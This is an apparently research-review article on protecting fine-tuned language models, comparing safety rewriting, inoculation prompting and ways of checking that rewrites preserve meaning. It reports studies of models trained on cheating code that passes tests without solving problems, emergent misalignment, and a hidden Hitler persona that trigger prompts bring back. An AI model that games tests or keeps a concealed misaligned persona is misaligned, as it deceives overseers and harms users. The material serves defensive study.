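| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.7% | 57.2% | 54.1% | 25.9% |
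| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.2% | 70.9% | 64.4% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3% | 76.2% | 71.5% | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 72.0% | 49.2% | 33.4% |

The harmless texts matter here, since closed-book rewriting barely helped three of the four models. Simple paraphrasing left Llama-3.1-8B complying with 73.3% of the requests, slightly worse than no defence. Open-book rewriting still left it complying with a third of them, about 16 times its original rate, so a provider could not rely on rewriting alone to make the model safe to release.

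Halloran and Bhatt did not test the simplest alternative, deleting the harmful examples. The nearest comparison comes from Maini and colleagues, who trained models of 1.7 billion parameters from scratch and tested them after fine-tuning on GSM8K. Keeping only the safest web pages raised harmful compliance from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding rewritten versions of the moderately harmful pages lowered it to 33.6%, and adding refusals based on the worst pages lowered it to 25.1%. This suggests that rewriting can work better than deletion in pretraining, when a model is first trained on these subjects. The result may not apply to a customer's model, which has already had safety training.

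Open-book rewriting takes fairly little time. For one backdoor attack on Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the total time for rewriting, training and testing from 4.68 to 6.48 minutes, or by 38.5%. The rewriting took 1.13 minutes on one graphics processor. At that rate, 10,000 examples of similar length would take about 14 minutes, plus the time needed to check the rewrites.

### The claim that performance is preserved

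Halloran and Bhatt conclude that rewriting does not significantly harm a model's performance. To test this, they rewrote LIMA, a small dataset of carefully chosen general instructions and answers, and trained the same four models on the original and rewritten versions. They then ran seven standard benchmarks. Six cover school science, common sense and general knowledge, and the seventh, IFEval, tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. The average scores, calculated from the paper's results, were:

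| Model | Original LIMA | Closed-book rewriting | Open-book rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.1 | 56.6 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.3 | 60.0 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8 | 70.5 | 67.1 |

These scores are good evidence that open-book rewriting did not damage the models' general abilities. However, the paper overstates the average improvement from closed-book rewriting on Qwen2.5-7B. It reports 8.1 points, but that is the percentage change, and the gain in points is 4.9.

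The benchmarks can't show whether the models learned what LIMA was meant to teach. A model can answer school science questions without learning anything from LIMA, because most of its knowledge comes from pretraining. The paper also gives no scores for the models before they were trained on LIMA. If that training lowered their scores, models trained on a rewritten version could score higher simply because they learned less from it. That would be a failure for a customer who is paying for the model to learn from the data.

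LIMA also lacks features that make a customer's data easy to damage, since it has no one-word labels that a rewrite could make wrong and few harmful passages that the task depends on. The forum's threat classifier could lose most of its accuracy without any change in these seven scores.

Papers on harmful fine-tuning often measure accuracy on the customer's task alongside harmfulness, according to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences. In *Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chen and Mueller (2024) measured task accuracy after rewriting responses, although their aim was to correct errors rather than to improve safety. They put wrong responses in 20% of the examples in an email-sorting dataset, then replaced a response only when a model rated its own answer as better with at least 80% confidence. They tested the trained models on emails they had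 held back. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 43.0% with the faulty data to 56.3% with the corrected data.

Chen and Mueller did not measure safety, and their data contained wrong answers for their method to correct. A safety rewriter often changes answers that are already right for the task, so it can improve accuracy much less and reduce it more.

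## Changing the prompts instead of the responses

A provider can also change the customer's prompts and leave the responses as they are. The main method is inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompts asking for the behaviour the finished model should not have. Nobody adds the instruction when the model is in use, so if the method works, the model behaves badly only when someone asks it to.

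### Spanish, capitals and cheating code

Two groups of researchers published the method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to school maths questions in Spanish, all in capital letters. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 answered unrelated questions the same way.

The researchers wanted the model to learn to write in capitals but not in Spanish. They added "You always speak in Spanish" to the system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) of every training example. When they tested the trained model without that line, it answered in English and still often used capitals. When they trained with "You always capitalize your responses" instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

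Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used training data with code that passes the given tests without solving the problem. One prompt asks for a function that finds the smallest prime divisor of a number and includes a test that the answer for 10 should be 2. The training response is a function that always returns 2, which passes the test but is wrong for odd numbers. To inoculate the model, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt that the code "should only work on the provided test case".

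They trained Qwen-2-7B on data in which every response cheated. Adding such instructions made the trained model cheat less and solve more problems correctly. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems than before training, although the training data contained no honest solutions. The researchers suggest it still learned to follow instructions and write valid Python.

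### Why it might work

Training changes a model less when the model already gives the response a high probability. Suppose the training responses are in Spanish and written in capitals. If the prompt tells the model to speak Spanish, a Spanish answer is already likely, so training does little to make Spanish the default. The prompt doesn't mention capitals, so the model still has to learn to use them.

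If this is right, the best inoculation prompts should be the ones that produce the bad behaviour most strongly before training. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly a prompt did this and how well it worked as an inoculation prompt in four of five cases. In the fifth, Qwen-2-7B, none of the prompts made the model cheat before training, yet some still worked. That model had not been instruction-tuned, which may be why it ignored them.

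Tan and colleagues tested the explanation in another way. They first taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. When they then trained it on capitalised Spanish, putting "You are Bob" in the system prompt worked about as well as naming the language, while "You are Alice" had a weaker effect. The meaning of the added text clearly matters, but the explanation doesn't yet predict how well a given prompt will work.

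Small changes in wording can matter a lot. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on maths conversations in which the user was always right, and the model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this, but the instruction worked much less well when it began with "Respond" instead of "Behave".

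### What it offers a provider

Inoculation leaves the customer's responses unchanged, so there is no rewriter to refuse the job, drop a diagnosis or soften a technical answer. For the heating company's chat, the provider could add "Suggest ways around safety devices if they restore the heating" to the prompt and train on the technician's original reply. The model might then learn the diagnosis but offer the bypass only when asked. Nobody has tested this case, and a householder could still ask for the bypass.

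Changing the prompts also takes little work, because the provider adds a line of text instead of generating new responses. The provider may not need to find the bad examples first. When Wichers and colleagues applied inoculation to clean data, they found no significant loss of performance on the tasks, although the models trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions.

The method can also limit damage that spreads beyond the customer's task. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues point out in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that this problem can be hard to detect from the fine-tuning data alone.

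Tan and colleagues nearly eliminated emergent misalignment on three datasets by adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. One of the datasets contained only unusual tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in their data. That could suit a customer whose odd-looking data is intentional, but it also means that a model trained on insecure code went on writing it.

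The provider has to know which behaviour to name, which is difficult when harmless data weakens refusals. The evidence on refusals is also mixed. Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more likely to follow instructions requesting the bad behaviour, and one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, also complied with more harmful requests in general. Two other models complied with slightly fewer harmful requests.

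A model with good safety training may also ignore the added instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for harmful advice often did not produce any, possibly because the model refused. The researchers generated ten rewordings and chose "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor." A clinic might well object to learning that the provider had put that line above its advice to patients.

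### When good behaviour depends on the added text

The method relies on the model linking the bad behaviour to the added text. But the model may also link the good behaviour to that text, and show less of both when the text is removed. This happened in the first experiment, where inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made its use of capitals less reliable. Tan and colleagues could not explain why, and it did not happen with a smaller Qwen model.

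Researchers investigated this in February 2026 by repeating and extending seven setups from the two original papers. They compared a fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings and with irrelevant lines, such as a fact about the planet Venus. If an irrelevant line also suppresses a trait, the model must have learned to behave differently when the line is there, since the line didn't ask for the trait.

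The goal in one setup was to teach a model French, but not playfulness, from answers that had both traits. A fixed prompt asking for playfulness suppressed both. The rewordings restored most of the French but only a little of the playfulness. Irrelevant lines also partly or completely suppressed some traits in this setup.

Results in the other setups were less consistent. In the setup with Spanish and capitals, the fixed prompt again weakened both traits, but irrelevant lines strengthened them. With insecure code, rewording the inoculation prompt removed its benefit against emergent misalignment. The coding setup with cheating solutions was inconclusive. Most results came from a single training run per condition, so the size of each effect is uncertain. Still, some of the apparent success of inoculation seems to come from testing the model in a different context from the one it was trained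 in.

### When bad behaviour comes back

The bad behaviour can also return without anyone asking for it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. They then tested it with other system prompts, including "You are a direct, honest assistant" and "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These harmless prompts brought out misaligned answers in this model, but not in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

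Another experiment mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The prompts for those 90 answers all specified an unusual format. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on this data without inoculation and then asked for its name in that format, 31% of its answers identified it as Hitler.

They then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without a system prompt, seven of them gave Hitler's name in at most 1% of answers. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate rose to nearly 100%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the training run, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could trigger the persona.

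A different inoculation prompt, which asked for answers that a well-known 20th-century person might have given, worked much better. The persona returned only under system prompts very similar to that one. A provider therefore can't assume that a result with one prompt will hold for another.

Inoculation prompting may be especially difficult with a customer's data, because people or other systems usually wrote the responses. Dubiński and colleagues used an inoculation prompt while training GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions. Tested with the same prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. When GPT-4.1 had written the answers, prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt caused no misalignment. Training on a model's own answers did not have this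 advantage in every model they tested.

Replacing ordinary words with an invented token doesn't solve the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model that learned to link unsafe behaviour to such a token. Three new prompts that resembled the training prompts but lacked the token all increased misalignment.

Mixing in harmless data has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on one part insecure code and four parts ordinary chat. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. Both methods can still reduce harm overall, but a provider that tests only with ordinary prompts may wrongly conclude that the behaviour has gone.

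### Inoculating only some examples

The obvious remedy is to add the instruction only to examples whose responses show the bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues tried this on a dataset that was half Spanish and half French. Without the instruction, GPT-4.1 learned to answer in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French.

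Later work on selective inoculation used data that mixed good and bad traits less neatly. Every response showed a wanted trait, either writing in capital letters or citing sources, and half also showed malice, made-up facts or flattery. Inoculating only the bad half preserved more of the capitalization than inoculating everything, and suppressed the bad traits about as well. For citing sources, the choice made almost no difference. Each result came from one training run, so the results show that selective inoculation can help, but not how often it does.

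Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, studied a harder case, in which 95% of the responses show both the wanted and the unwanted trait. They call their method stratified inoculation. Suppose nearly all the responses are in French and in capitals, and the customer wants only the French:

1. Find the few examples that are clearly free of capitals.
2. Add "You write every response in ALL CAPS" to all the others.
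3. Give the clean examples a variety of different prompts. An earlier account by Dymkiewicz and colleagues lists some of these, including a request to be supportive, a fact about snow leopards and an instruction to use only lowercase letters.
4. Repeat the clean examples until they make up 25% of the training data instead of 5%.

The clean examples show the model that, without the added instruction, it should still use French but not capitals. Standard inoculation has no such examples.

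The researchers tested six pairs of traits on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. On average, stratified inoculation preserved more of the wanted trait than standard inoculation, and nearly as much as training on entirely clean data. In all six setups, it also reduced the unwanted trait under prompts that did not ask for it. Part of the improvement came from repeating the clean examples, since standard inoculation also improved with the same repetitions, though not as much.

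Inoculating a clean response does little harm, but if a response in capitals gets into the clean group, the model starts to use capitals without being asked. A provider should therefore inoculate any example it is unsure about. But the researchers built their data to know which examples were clean, then introduced sorting errors at random. A real classifier might instead consistently miss one subtle kind of bad behaviour.

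Users can also still elicit the unwanted trait by asking for it. To limit this, the researchers added a password to the instruction on the bad examples and used wrong passwords on some clean ones. The trait then appeared much less often without the right password. A provider that hosts the model could remove the password from incoming requests, but it couldn't do so if the customer downloaded the weights and ran the model elsewhere.

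Stratified inoculation changes the balance of the customer's data without changing any responses. In the earlier account by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, 250 clean examples were repeated to make up 1,250 of the 5,000 training examples, so each appeared five times on average. If most of a heating company's clean chats were about one type of boiler, the model would learn far more about that type than the company intended.

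### Why the customer cannot find the cause

Suppose the heating company trained its model to ask two diagnostic questions before giving advice, but the model often skips them in use. The company would probably suspect that its examples were too few or poor. It might pay someone to write more, and the provider would add the same hidden text to those too.

The provider's training figures might not reveal the problem. If the provider also added the text to the validation examples, the model could score well on them and still skip the questions in real conversations.

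The direct test is to put the added text back and see whether the behaviour returns, as Dubiński and colleagues did with the Hitler persona. The company can't do this without knowing the text. It could guess, but wording matters so much that a failed guess would prove little. Other tests of the finished model would show that the diagnostic questions were missing, but not why.

The company could also trigger bad behaviour by accident. It might use "You are a direct, honest assistant" as its own system prompt, with no reason to think it risky. If the model then gave hostile answers, the company would find no explanation in its data or its prompt.

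The provider is in a much better position to predict which prompts will bring suppressed behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts most likely to do so produce internal activity similar to the inoculation prompt's. A provider could measure this similarity for the system prompts its customers use, but a customer with only an endpoint could not. The provider could also tell the customer what text it added and to which examples. The customer could then test the model with and without the added text, and avoid similar wording.

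### Making the users less agreeable

A provider can also rewrite the user's messages in each training conversation. Cheung and Yang (2026) tried this in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, on models meant to learn a warmer style. Warm training conversations can teach a model to go along with whatever the user wants, including harmful requests. Cheung and Yang reasoned that a model might avoid this if the users in its training conversations were blunt and sceptical.

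They took about 3,000 conversations from a public collection and used GPT-4o to make three versions. One made the responses warmer and left the users alone. Another made the users blunter and kept the original responses. The third made the users blunter and the responses both warm and calming. The table shows how often each model complied with 300 harmful requests:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Warm responses only | Blunt users only | Blunt users and warm, calming responses |
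|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 38.0% | 51.7% | 18.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7% | 56.3% | 22.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% | 49.0% | 35.7% | 41.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7% | 36.0% | 32.3% | 26.7% |

Making the users' prompts blunt and keeping the original responses gave the lowest rate of compliance with harmful requests on three of the four models. But it did not reliably make the models warmer. The warmth score fell slightly on two models and rose by 0.004 on Llama and 0.009 on SmolLM3, whereas warm responses alone raised it by 0.008 to 0.030. Rewriting the responses as well raised the score on all four models, by 0.009 to 0.022, but lost some of the safety benefit. The loss was largest on SmolLM3, which then complied with more harmful requests than before fine-tuning.

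Cheung and Yang's experiment doesn't quite support their conclusion that rewriting only the users' messages defeats the purpose of training for warmth. That version kept the original responses, which nobody had made warm, so the model had little warmth to learn. They also did not train a model on the untouched conversations, so it is unclear how much of the safety came from the blunt user messages. A provider would need to know what happens when a customer's warm responses are left unchanged and only the users' messages are rewritten, which the experiment did not test.

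The full method also made some answers less useful. One model, asked five increasingly specific questions about a hacking tool, gave a general overview each time. This kept it from helping an attacker, but it would frustrate an honest security tester. The models also scored 1.5 to 3.9 percentage points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than before fine-tuning.

Rewriting users' prompts can also change what the users are asking for. GPT-4o was told to keep the request the same and change only the tone. In a manual check of 100 rewritten examples, 95 kept the original content. At that rate, about 150 of the 3,069 examples in the full version would have had some of their content lost or changed.

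## Checking that a rewrite keeps the meaning

A rewrite preserves meaning if the correct output for the customer's task stays the same. If *x* is the original example, *x′* is the rewritten one and *y*\* is the task's answer key, the condition is

*y*\*(*x′*) = *y*\*(*x*)

For the forum, the answer key is the label its moderators would choose, so a softened threat fails the condition.

When the provider rewrites responses instead of prompts, the condition applies to the parts of the response that the customer needs. In the boiler chat, those are the diagnosis and the instructions for checking the flame sensor. Before anyone can check the rewrite, someone has to decide which parts it must keep.

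### One paraphrase, four tasks

Suppose a householder writes to the heating company, "Boiler's packed in again, ain't it? Third time since Christmas. Absolute joke." A rewriter turns this into "The boiler has stopped working for the third time since Christmas."

The label "boiler fault" is still correct if the company is training a model to sort messages by topic, but the label "angry" is wrong if it is sorting them by sentiment, because the rewritten sentence is neutral. The rewrite also removes "packed in" and "ain't it", which a model would learn from to recognise dialects, and the writer's clipped style, which a model would learn from to identify authors.

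*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition to test language models that evaluate text. It points out that making a sentence more formal is harmless if the task is to check how strongly it states a claim, but not if the task is to rate its tone. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to whether it matters, since a two-word edit can change the correct answer and rewriting a whole paragraph may leave it the same.

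Language models often change the tone of a text without being told to. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, collected 23,347 sentences containing slurs, slang and other expressions, and told GPT-4o-mini only to paraphrase them. Ten native English speakers with experience in linguistics then sorted a sample of originals and paraphrases into four classes, without knowing which were which. The paraphrase stayed in the same class for 87.1% of formal sentences, 51.8% of informal ones, 37.9% of derogatory ones and 15.6% of taboo ones. More than half of the taboo sentences became informal.

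If a customer were training a model to recognise these classes and the provider kept the old labels, about 84% of the taboo examples would be mislabelled. Some of the difference may come from inconsistent labelling by the experts, but most of the changes were towards politeness.

Six open models also sorted the sentences. Their labels matched the experts' on only 35% to 52% of them, and several models tended to put a paraphrase in the same class as its original. A provider that used one of these models to check rewrites could miss much of the damage to tone.

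### Paraphrases as extra training data

Research on data augmentation, which enlarges a small dataset with altered copies of its examples, offers some evidence on when a label still fits an example after rewriting. Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), a method from 2019, replaces words with synonyms and inserts, swaps or deletes words at random, so it could easily delete the "not" from "not a threat". Back-translation translates a text into another language and back. Newer methods use a language model to paraphrase the text.

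*Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) compared these methods on seven datasets, using 5,000 training examples from each and adding about one altered text per original. The table shows the trained classifiers' macro F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and give rare classes as much weight as common ones.

| Task | No added text | EDA | Back-translation | Language-model paraphrase |
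|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 sentiments | 0.874 | 0.877 | 0.876 | 0.879 |
| News, 4 topics | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 topics | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Questions, 6 types | 0.903 | 0.955 | 0.961 | 0.948 |
| Short messages, 6 emotions | 0.801 | 0.861 | 0.850 | 0.823 |
| Social media posts, 13 emotions | 0.460 | 0.590 | 0.595 | 0.557 |
| Social media posts, 28 emotions | 0.182 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.237 |

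The choice of method made almost no difference for topics and simple sentiment. For emotions, the language model's paraphrases helped, but less than the cruder edits did. Perhaps the paraphrases kept the subject of a post but blurred the difference between annoyance and anger. Inoshita gives a similar explanation, that text from language models preserves the differences between classes less well, but the scores alone don't prove it.

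A safety rewriter could do more damage than these figures suggest, because it replaces the original texts. Augmentation keeps them, so every classifier in the table was also trained on 5,000 unaltered texts.

Rare classes are especially vulnerable to bad rewrites. Some of the 28 emotions had as few as three training examples, so one bad rewrite would make a third of the examples for such an emotion wrong. Six emotions, including grief and relief, scored zero in every run with EDA or back-translation.

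The language of the data matters too. *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026), a study of the West African languages Hausa and Fongbe, warns that translation may be poor for languages with little training data. Back-translation then carries the translator's mistakes into the new examples.

### Removing offence and keeping the content

Detoxification research is closer to safety rewriting because it tries to remove offensive language while keeping the rest of the message. The two aims often conflict. According to *AMEND* (2026), which proposes a detoxification method, masking offensive words removes the toxicity but makes the text less fluent, while free paraphrasing often changes the original message.

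Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, compared narrow and broad edits of 60 offensive texts. A model could change only the words marked as harmful in the narrow version, but could rewrite the whole sentence in the broad one. Thirty-one people compared the results. They preferred the broad version of 39 texts and the narrow version of 15, with no clear winner for the other six. Fourteen of those 15 texts were in the half that Park had classed as strongly offensive.

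People who chose the narrow version mostly thought the broad one changed too much or lost meaning. Those who chose the broad version mostly thought the narrow one left too much harm or that the broad one removed it better. Both failures matter to a provider, because changing too much damages the customer's data and removing too little harm leaves the safety problem in place.

Which method scored better depended on how the automatic measures were weighted. On 30 of the texts, Park combined a similarity score with a toxicity score, much as Shao and colleagues did when they chose among rewrites. Narrow editing won 87% of the comparisons when all the weight was on similarity, but 23% when it was all on toxicity. *AMEND* avoids part of this problem by requiring a rewrite to reach a minimum score on each measure before ranking it against the others.

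A more direct test is to train a model on the rewritten data and test what it learned. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), using 10,000 invented company descriptions. In each description, the identity of the incoming chief executive was private and the rest was public. A model trained on the original descriptions correctly answered 32% of questions about public facts and 26% of those about private facts. After a commercial tool had removed personal names, the trained model answered no questions of either kind correctly. After a language model had rewritten the descriptions to remove only the private facts, the trained model correctly answered 25% of the public questions and none of the private ones.

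Rewriting therefore worked far better than redaction, but the model still lost more than a fifth of its accuracy on public facts, which a customer might notice.

Jiang and colleagues also rewrote 100,000 pairs of messages from a notoriously abusive section of the web forum 4chan. The average toxicity score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, and a model trained on the rewritten messages answered 92% of quiz questions about facts in the originals. Many facts therefore survived, but the number lost is unknown because the researchers did not train a model on the original messages for comparison. The rewriter also chose the facts for the quiz. A forum would need a different test, such as whether the trained model could still recognise abuse.

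### Embedding similarity

A common automatic check turns the original and the rewrite into embeddings, the lists of numbers that Halloran and Bhatt used to find similar texts, and accepts the rewrite if the two embeddings have a high enough cosine similarity. Yuan and colleagues looked at a sample of pairs and then set the threshold at 0.70 for their rewritten hate speech.

A similarity check can be close to useless for catching the errors that matter most. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested one from a working system, where it was meant to stop rewriting from changing an instruction. The check accepted any rewrite that scored at least 0.60, and it accepted all 56 rewrites that Frias gave it in which the meaning was broken. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96.

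A stricter threshold would not have helped much, because the broken rewrites scored between 0.83 and almost 1, and 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99. The check mostly measured how much the wording had changed. A single new word may be enough to reverse an instruction, and a faithful rewrite can replace nearly every word.

Frias also calculated how often a faithful rewrite would score higher than a broken one. Guessing would give 0.5. For changes from "must" to "should", the result was 0 on one set of texts and 0.125 on another, so the broken versions almost always scored higher. The results for changed quantities were nearly as bad, at 0.16 and 0.07. For added or removed negation, the result was about 0.44 on both sets.

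These were small tests of one system. Some other embedding models separated reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both kept the same amount of the original wording, but replacing the system's embedding model with the best of them did not fix the check. Other research has found similar weaknesses. Most of the general-purpose models tested in *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) failed a simple example in which a paraphrase should have scored much higher than a negated sentence. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026), negation became harder to detect as sentences got longer.

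### Entailment and answer matching

Another check uses a model trained to predict whether one text follows from another, a relation called entailment. A two-way check accepts a rewrite only if each version follows from the other. This should catch a lost hedge, because "the sensor is dirty" doesn't follow from "the sensor may be dirty". It should also catch an omitted diagnosis, because the original wouldn't follow from the rewrite.

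*D-Judge* (2026) tested a two-way check on 100 rewritten responses. People agreed that 90% of the rewrites it accepted gave the same amount of usable information as the original, but they noticed changes in the other 10%. The check did better than an embedding check with a threshold of 0.8.

Frias got a much worse result. An entailment model scored 0.83 on one set of texts but only 0.53, little better than guessing, on a set written separately. The two studies used different texts and different definitions of a faithful rewrite, so they don't contradict each other. A provider should test the check on data like the customer's before relying on it.

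Two-way entailment also conflicts with safety rewriting. If the rewriter correctly removes the valve bypass from the boiler chat, the new version no longer entails the original, so the check should reject the rewrite. The provider would have to apply the check only to the parts that should stay the same.

When a task has short, definite answers, the provider can compare the answers from before and after the rewrite. For a maths problem, software can extract the final number from both versions. For a rewritten prompt, another model can label the new text using the customer's rules, without seeing the stored label, and the provider can check whether the two labels match.

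Answer matching can miss errors outside the answer. For example, a maths solution may reach the right number by a wrong method, and a support reply may name the right part but give the wrong instructions for replacing it. If the model that applies the labels misclassifies certain comments, it will also reject good rewrites of them.

### Language models as judges

A provider can also ask a language model whether the original and the rewrite mean the same thing. This is more flexible than a similarity score because the instructions can describe the customer's task. But *AMEND* notes that the order of the options and length tend to sway model judges, and that these judges tend to prefer their own output. This preference is a particular risk when the same model writes and checks the rewrite, as in the work by Yuan and colleagues.

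Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on scientific claims and small edits to them. Human annotators had identified which edits changed whether a claim overstated its evidence. The judges kept the same verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit should have made no difference, but changed it only 31.9% of the time when they should have.

The judges were 12 percentage points less sensitive to edits that strengthened a claim than to edits that widened its scope. Changing "may improve performance in this basin" to "improves performance in all basins" widens a claim, while adding "substantially and consistently" strengthens it. Such a judge could therefore miss a rewrite that turns "may" into "will".

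The judges assessed claims against evidence, which is a different task from comparing an original with its rewrite. Seeing both versions side by side might make changes easier to spot. But the experiment exposes the mistake of testing a judge only on harmless paraphrases, which a provider could easily make. A judge that accepts everything would get a perfect score on such a test.

The better test is to plant errors in some of the rewrites and count how many the judge finds. The table lists errors that could be planted in the boiler company's data and other checks that might catch them.

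| Type of error | Original | Faulty rewrite | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Do not relight the boiler" | "Relight the boiler" | Flag any change in negative words, then have someone compare the texts |
| Number | "Wait 5 minutes" | "Wait 15 minutes" | Compare all numbers and units exactly |
| Hedge | "The sensor may be dirty" | "The sensor is dirty" | Flag changes in words such as "may", "must" and "should" |
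| Name | "Order a sensor for the B20" | "Order a sensor for the boiler" | Compare names and product codes with the original |
| Format | A one-word label | A full sentence containing the label | Run the file through the customer's own software |

Exact comparisons are useful because they don't rely on a model to judge similarity. But they also flag good rewrites, such as one that replaces "not open" with "closed", so a person or a well-tested judge has to decide the doubtful cases.

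### Leaving text alone

The safest way to preserve text that needs no change is not to send it to the rewriter. A model told to leave text alone may still change it. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewriter built at Meta to change unsafe passages and copy safe ones exactly. Before training for this job, it copied only about 10% of the safe passages exactly.

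Training raised the overlap between the safe passages and their copies to about 98% of tokens. The passages were up to 128 tokens long, so an average of two or three tokens could still differ, and one of them might be a "not" or a dose.

Ordinary software can copy text without errors, so for the boiler chat, a provider could send the rewriter only the sentences about the valve and paste the result back between the untouched ones. Someone would still need to check that the new passage fits, since another sentence might refer to the deleted step.

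### What human checks can settle

Automatic checks depend on people to decide which rewrites are correct, but people disagree too. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had four researchers judge 282 scientific claims after a rewriter was told to reword them without changing their meaning. The researchers accepted 81.8% of the rewrites.

The reviewers agreed that most rewrites were faithful, but they often disagreed about which ones had failed. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.25. Kappa can be misleadingly low when most answers are the same, and a measure designed for that situation gave 0.71.

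One rewrite changed "13% were smokers" to "roughly 13%". The change is harmless if the customer wants a model to summarise medical studies for the public, but it could be an error if the model has to extract exact results. Reviewers need the customer's task and labelling rules, and preferably examples of acceptable and unacceptable changes.

Wu and colleagues also asked 11 models whether the original and rewritten claims matched a table or figure. Most were not significantly less accurate on the rewritten claims. However, a more cautious tone made the models more likely to call a claim supported, whether or not it was. These models had not been trained on the rewrites, so the result shows only that many small changes in wording made little difference to this task.

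### PolicyMem: safe rewrites are not always good ones

A rewriter can pass a safety check almost every time and still produce many poor rewrites. *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that rewrites a chatbot's unsafe responses before users see them. An assessor estimates which safety policies a response breaks. The rewriter receives descriptions of those policies and writes a new response, which the assessor then checks.

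After one rewrite, the assessor accepted 99.1% of the responses it had flagged, and after three it accepted at least 99.9%. But the researchers had trained the rewriter on examples that the same assessor rated as safe, so a high pass rate was to be expected.

They also had two other models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2, rate the rewrites from 1 to 4 on safety, preservation of legitimate information, and helpfulness with the safe part of the request. A rewrite counted as good if it scored at least 3 on every criterion that applied. The table shows the average results on five datasets, with one rewrite per response.

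| Rewriter | Safety | Information | Helpfulness | Good rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, no special training | 2.59 | 3.65 | 2.26 | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, no special training | 3.49 | 3.56 | 2.88 | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with GPT-4o as teacher | 3.80 | 3.48 | 2.83 | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with PolicyMem | 3.98 | 3.50 | 2.84 | 76.8% |

PolicyMem doubled the share of good rewrites from the small Qwen model and came close to a perfect safety score. But almost a quarter of its rewrites failed at least one criterion, and judging by the scores, the main problem was helpfulness. A provider that used such a rewriter on training data and checked only for safety could accept many unhelpful answers and teach the customer's model to give more of them.

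The information score is also too generous for some customers. The judges were told not to penalise the removal of harmful content, and to give full marks if the original response contained nothing legitimate to preserve. This makes sense for a public chatbot, but a rewriter could turn the forum's threat into a polite request and lose no marks, even though it had removed the only words that justified the label.

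### Tasks that need the harmful text

If the harmful words determine the correct output, no rewrite can remove them without changing the meaning. The provider could change the label to match the new text, but then the dataset would contain fewer examples of what the customer wants to detect.

Moderation is the clearest case. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes a system that generates varied hate speech for training detectors, because many existing datasets are small and cover some groups poorly. Detectors trained on this data did well on four outside benchmarks, with results close to those of commercial language models. The research did not test the effect of rewriting the hate speech, but generating these examples and then removing the hate from them would make little sense.

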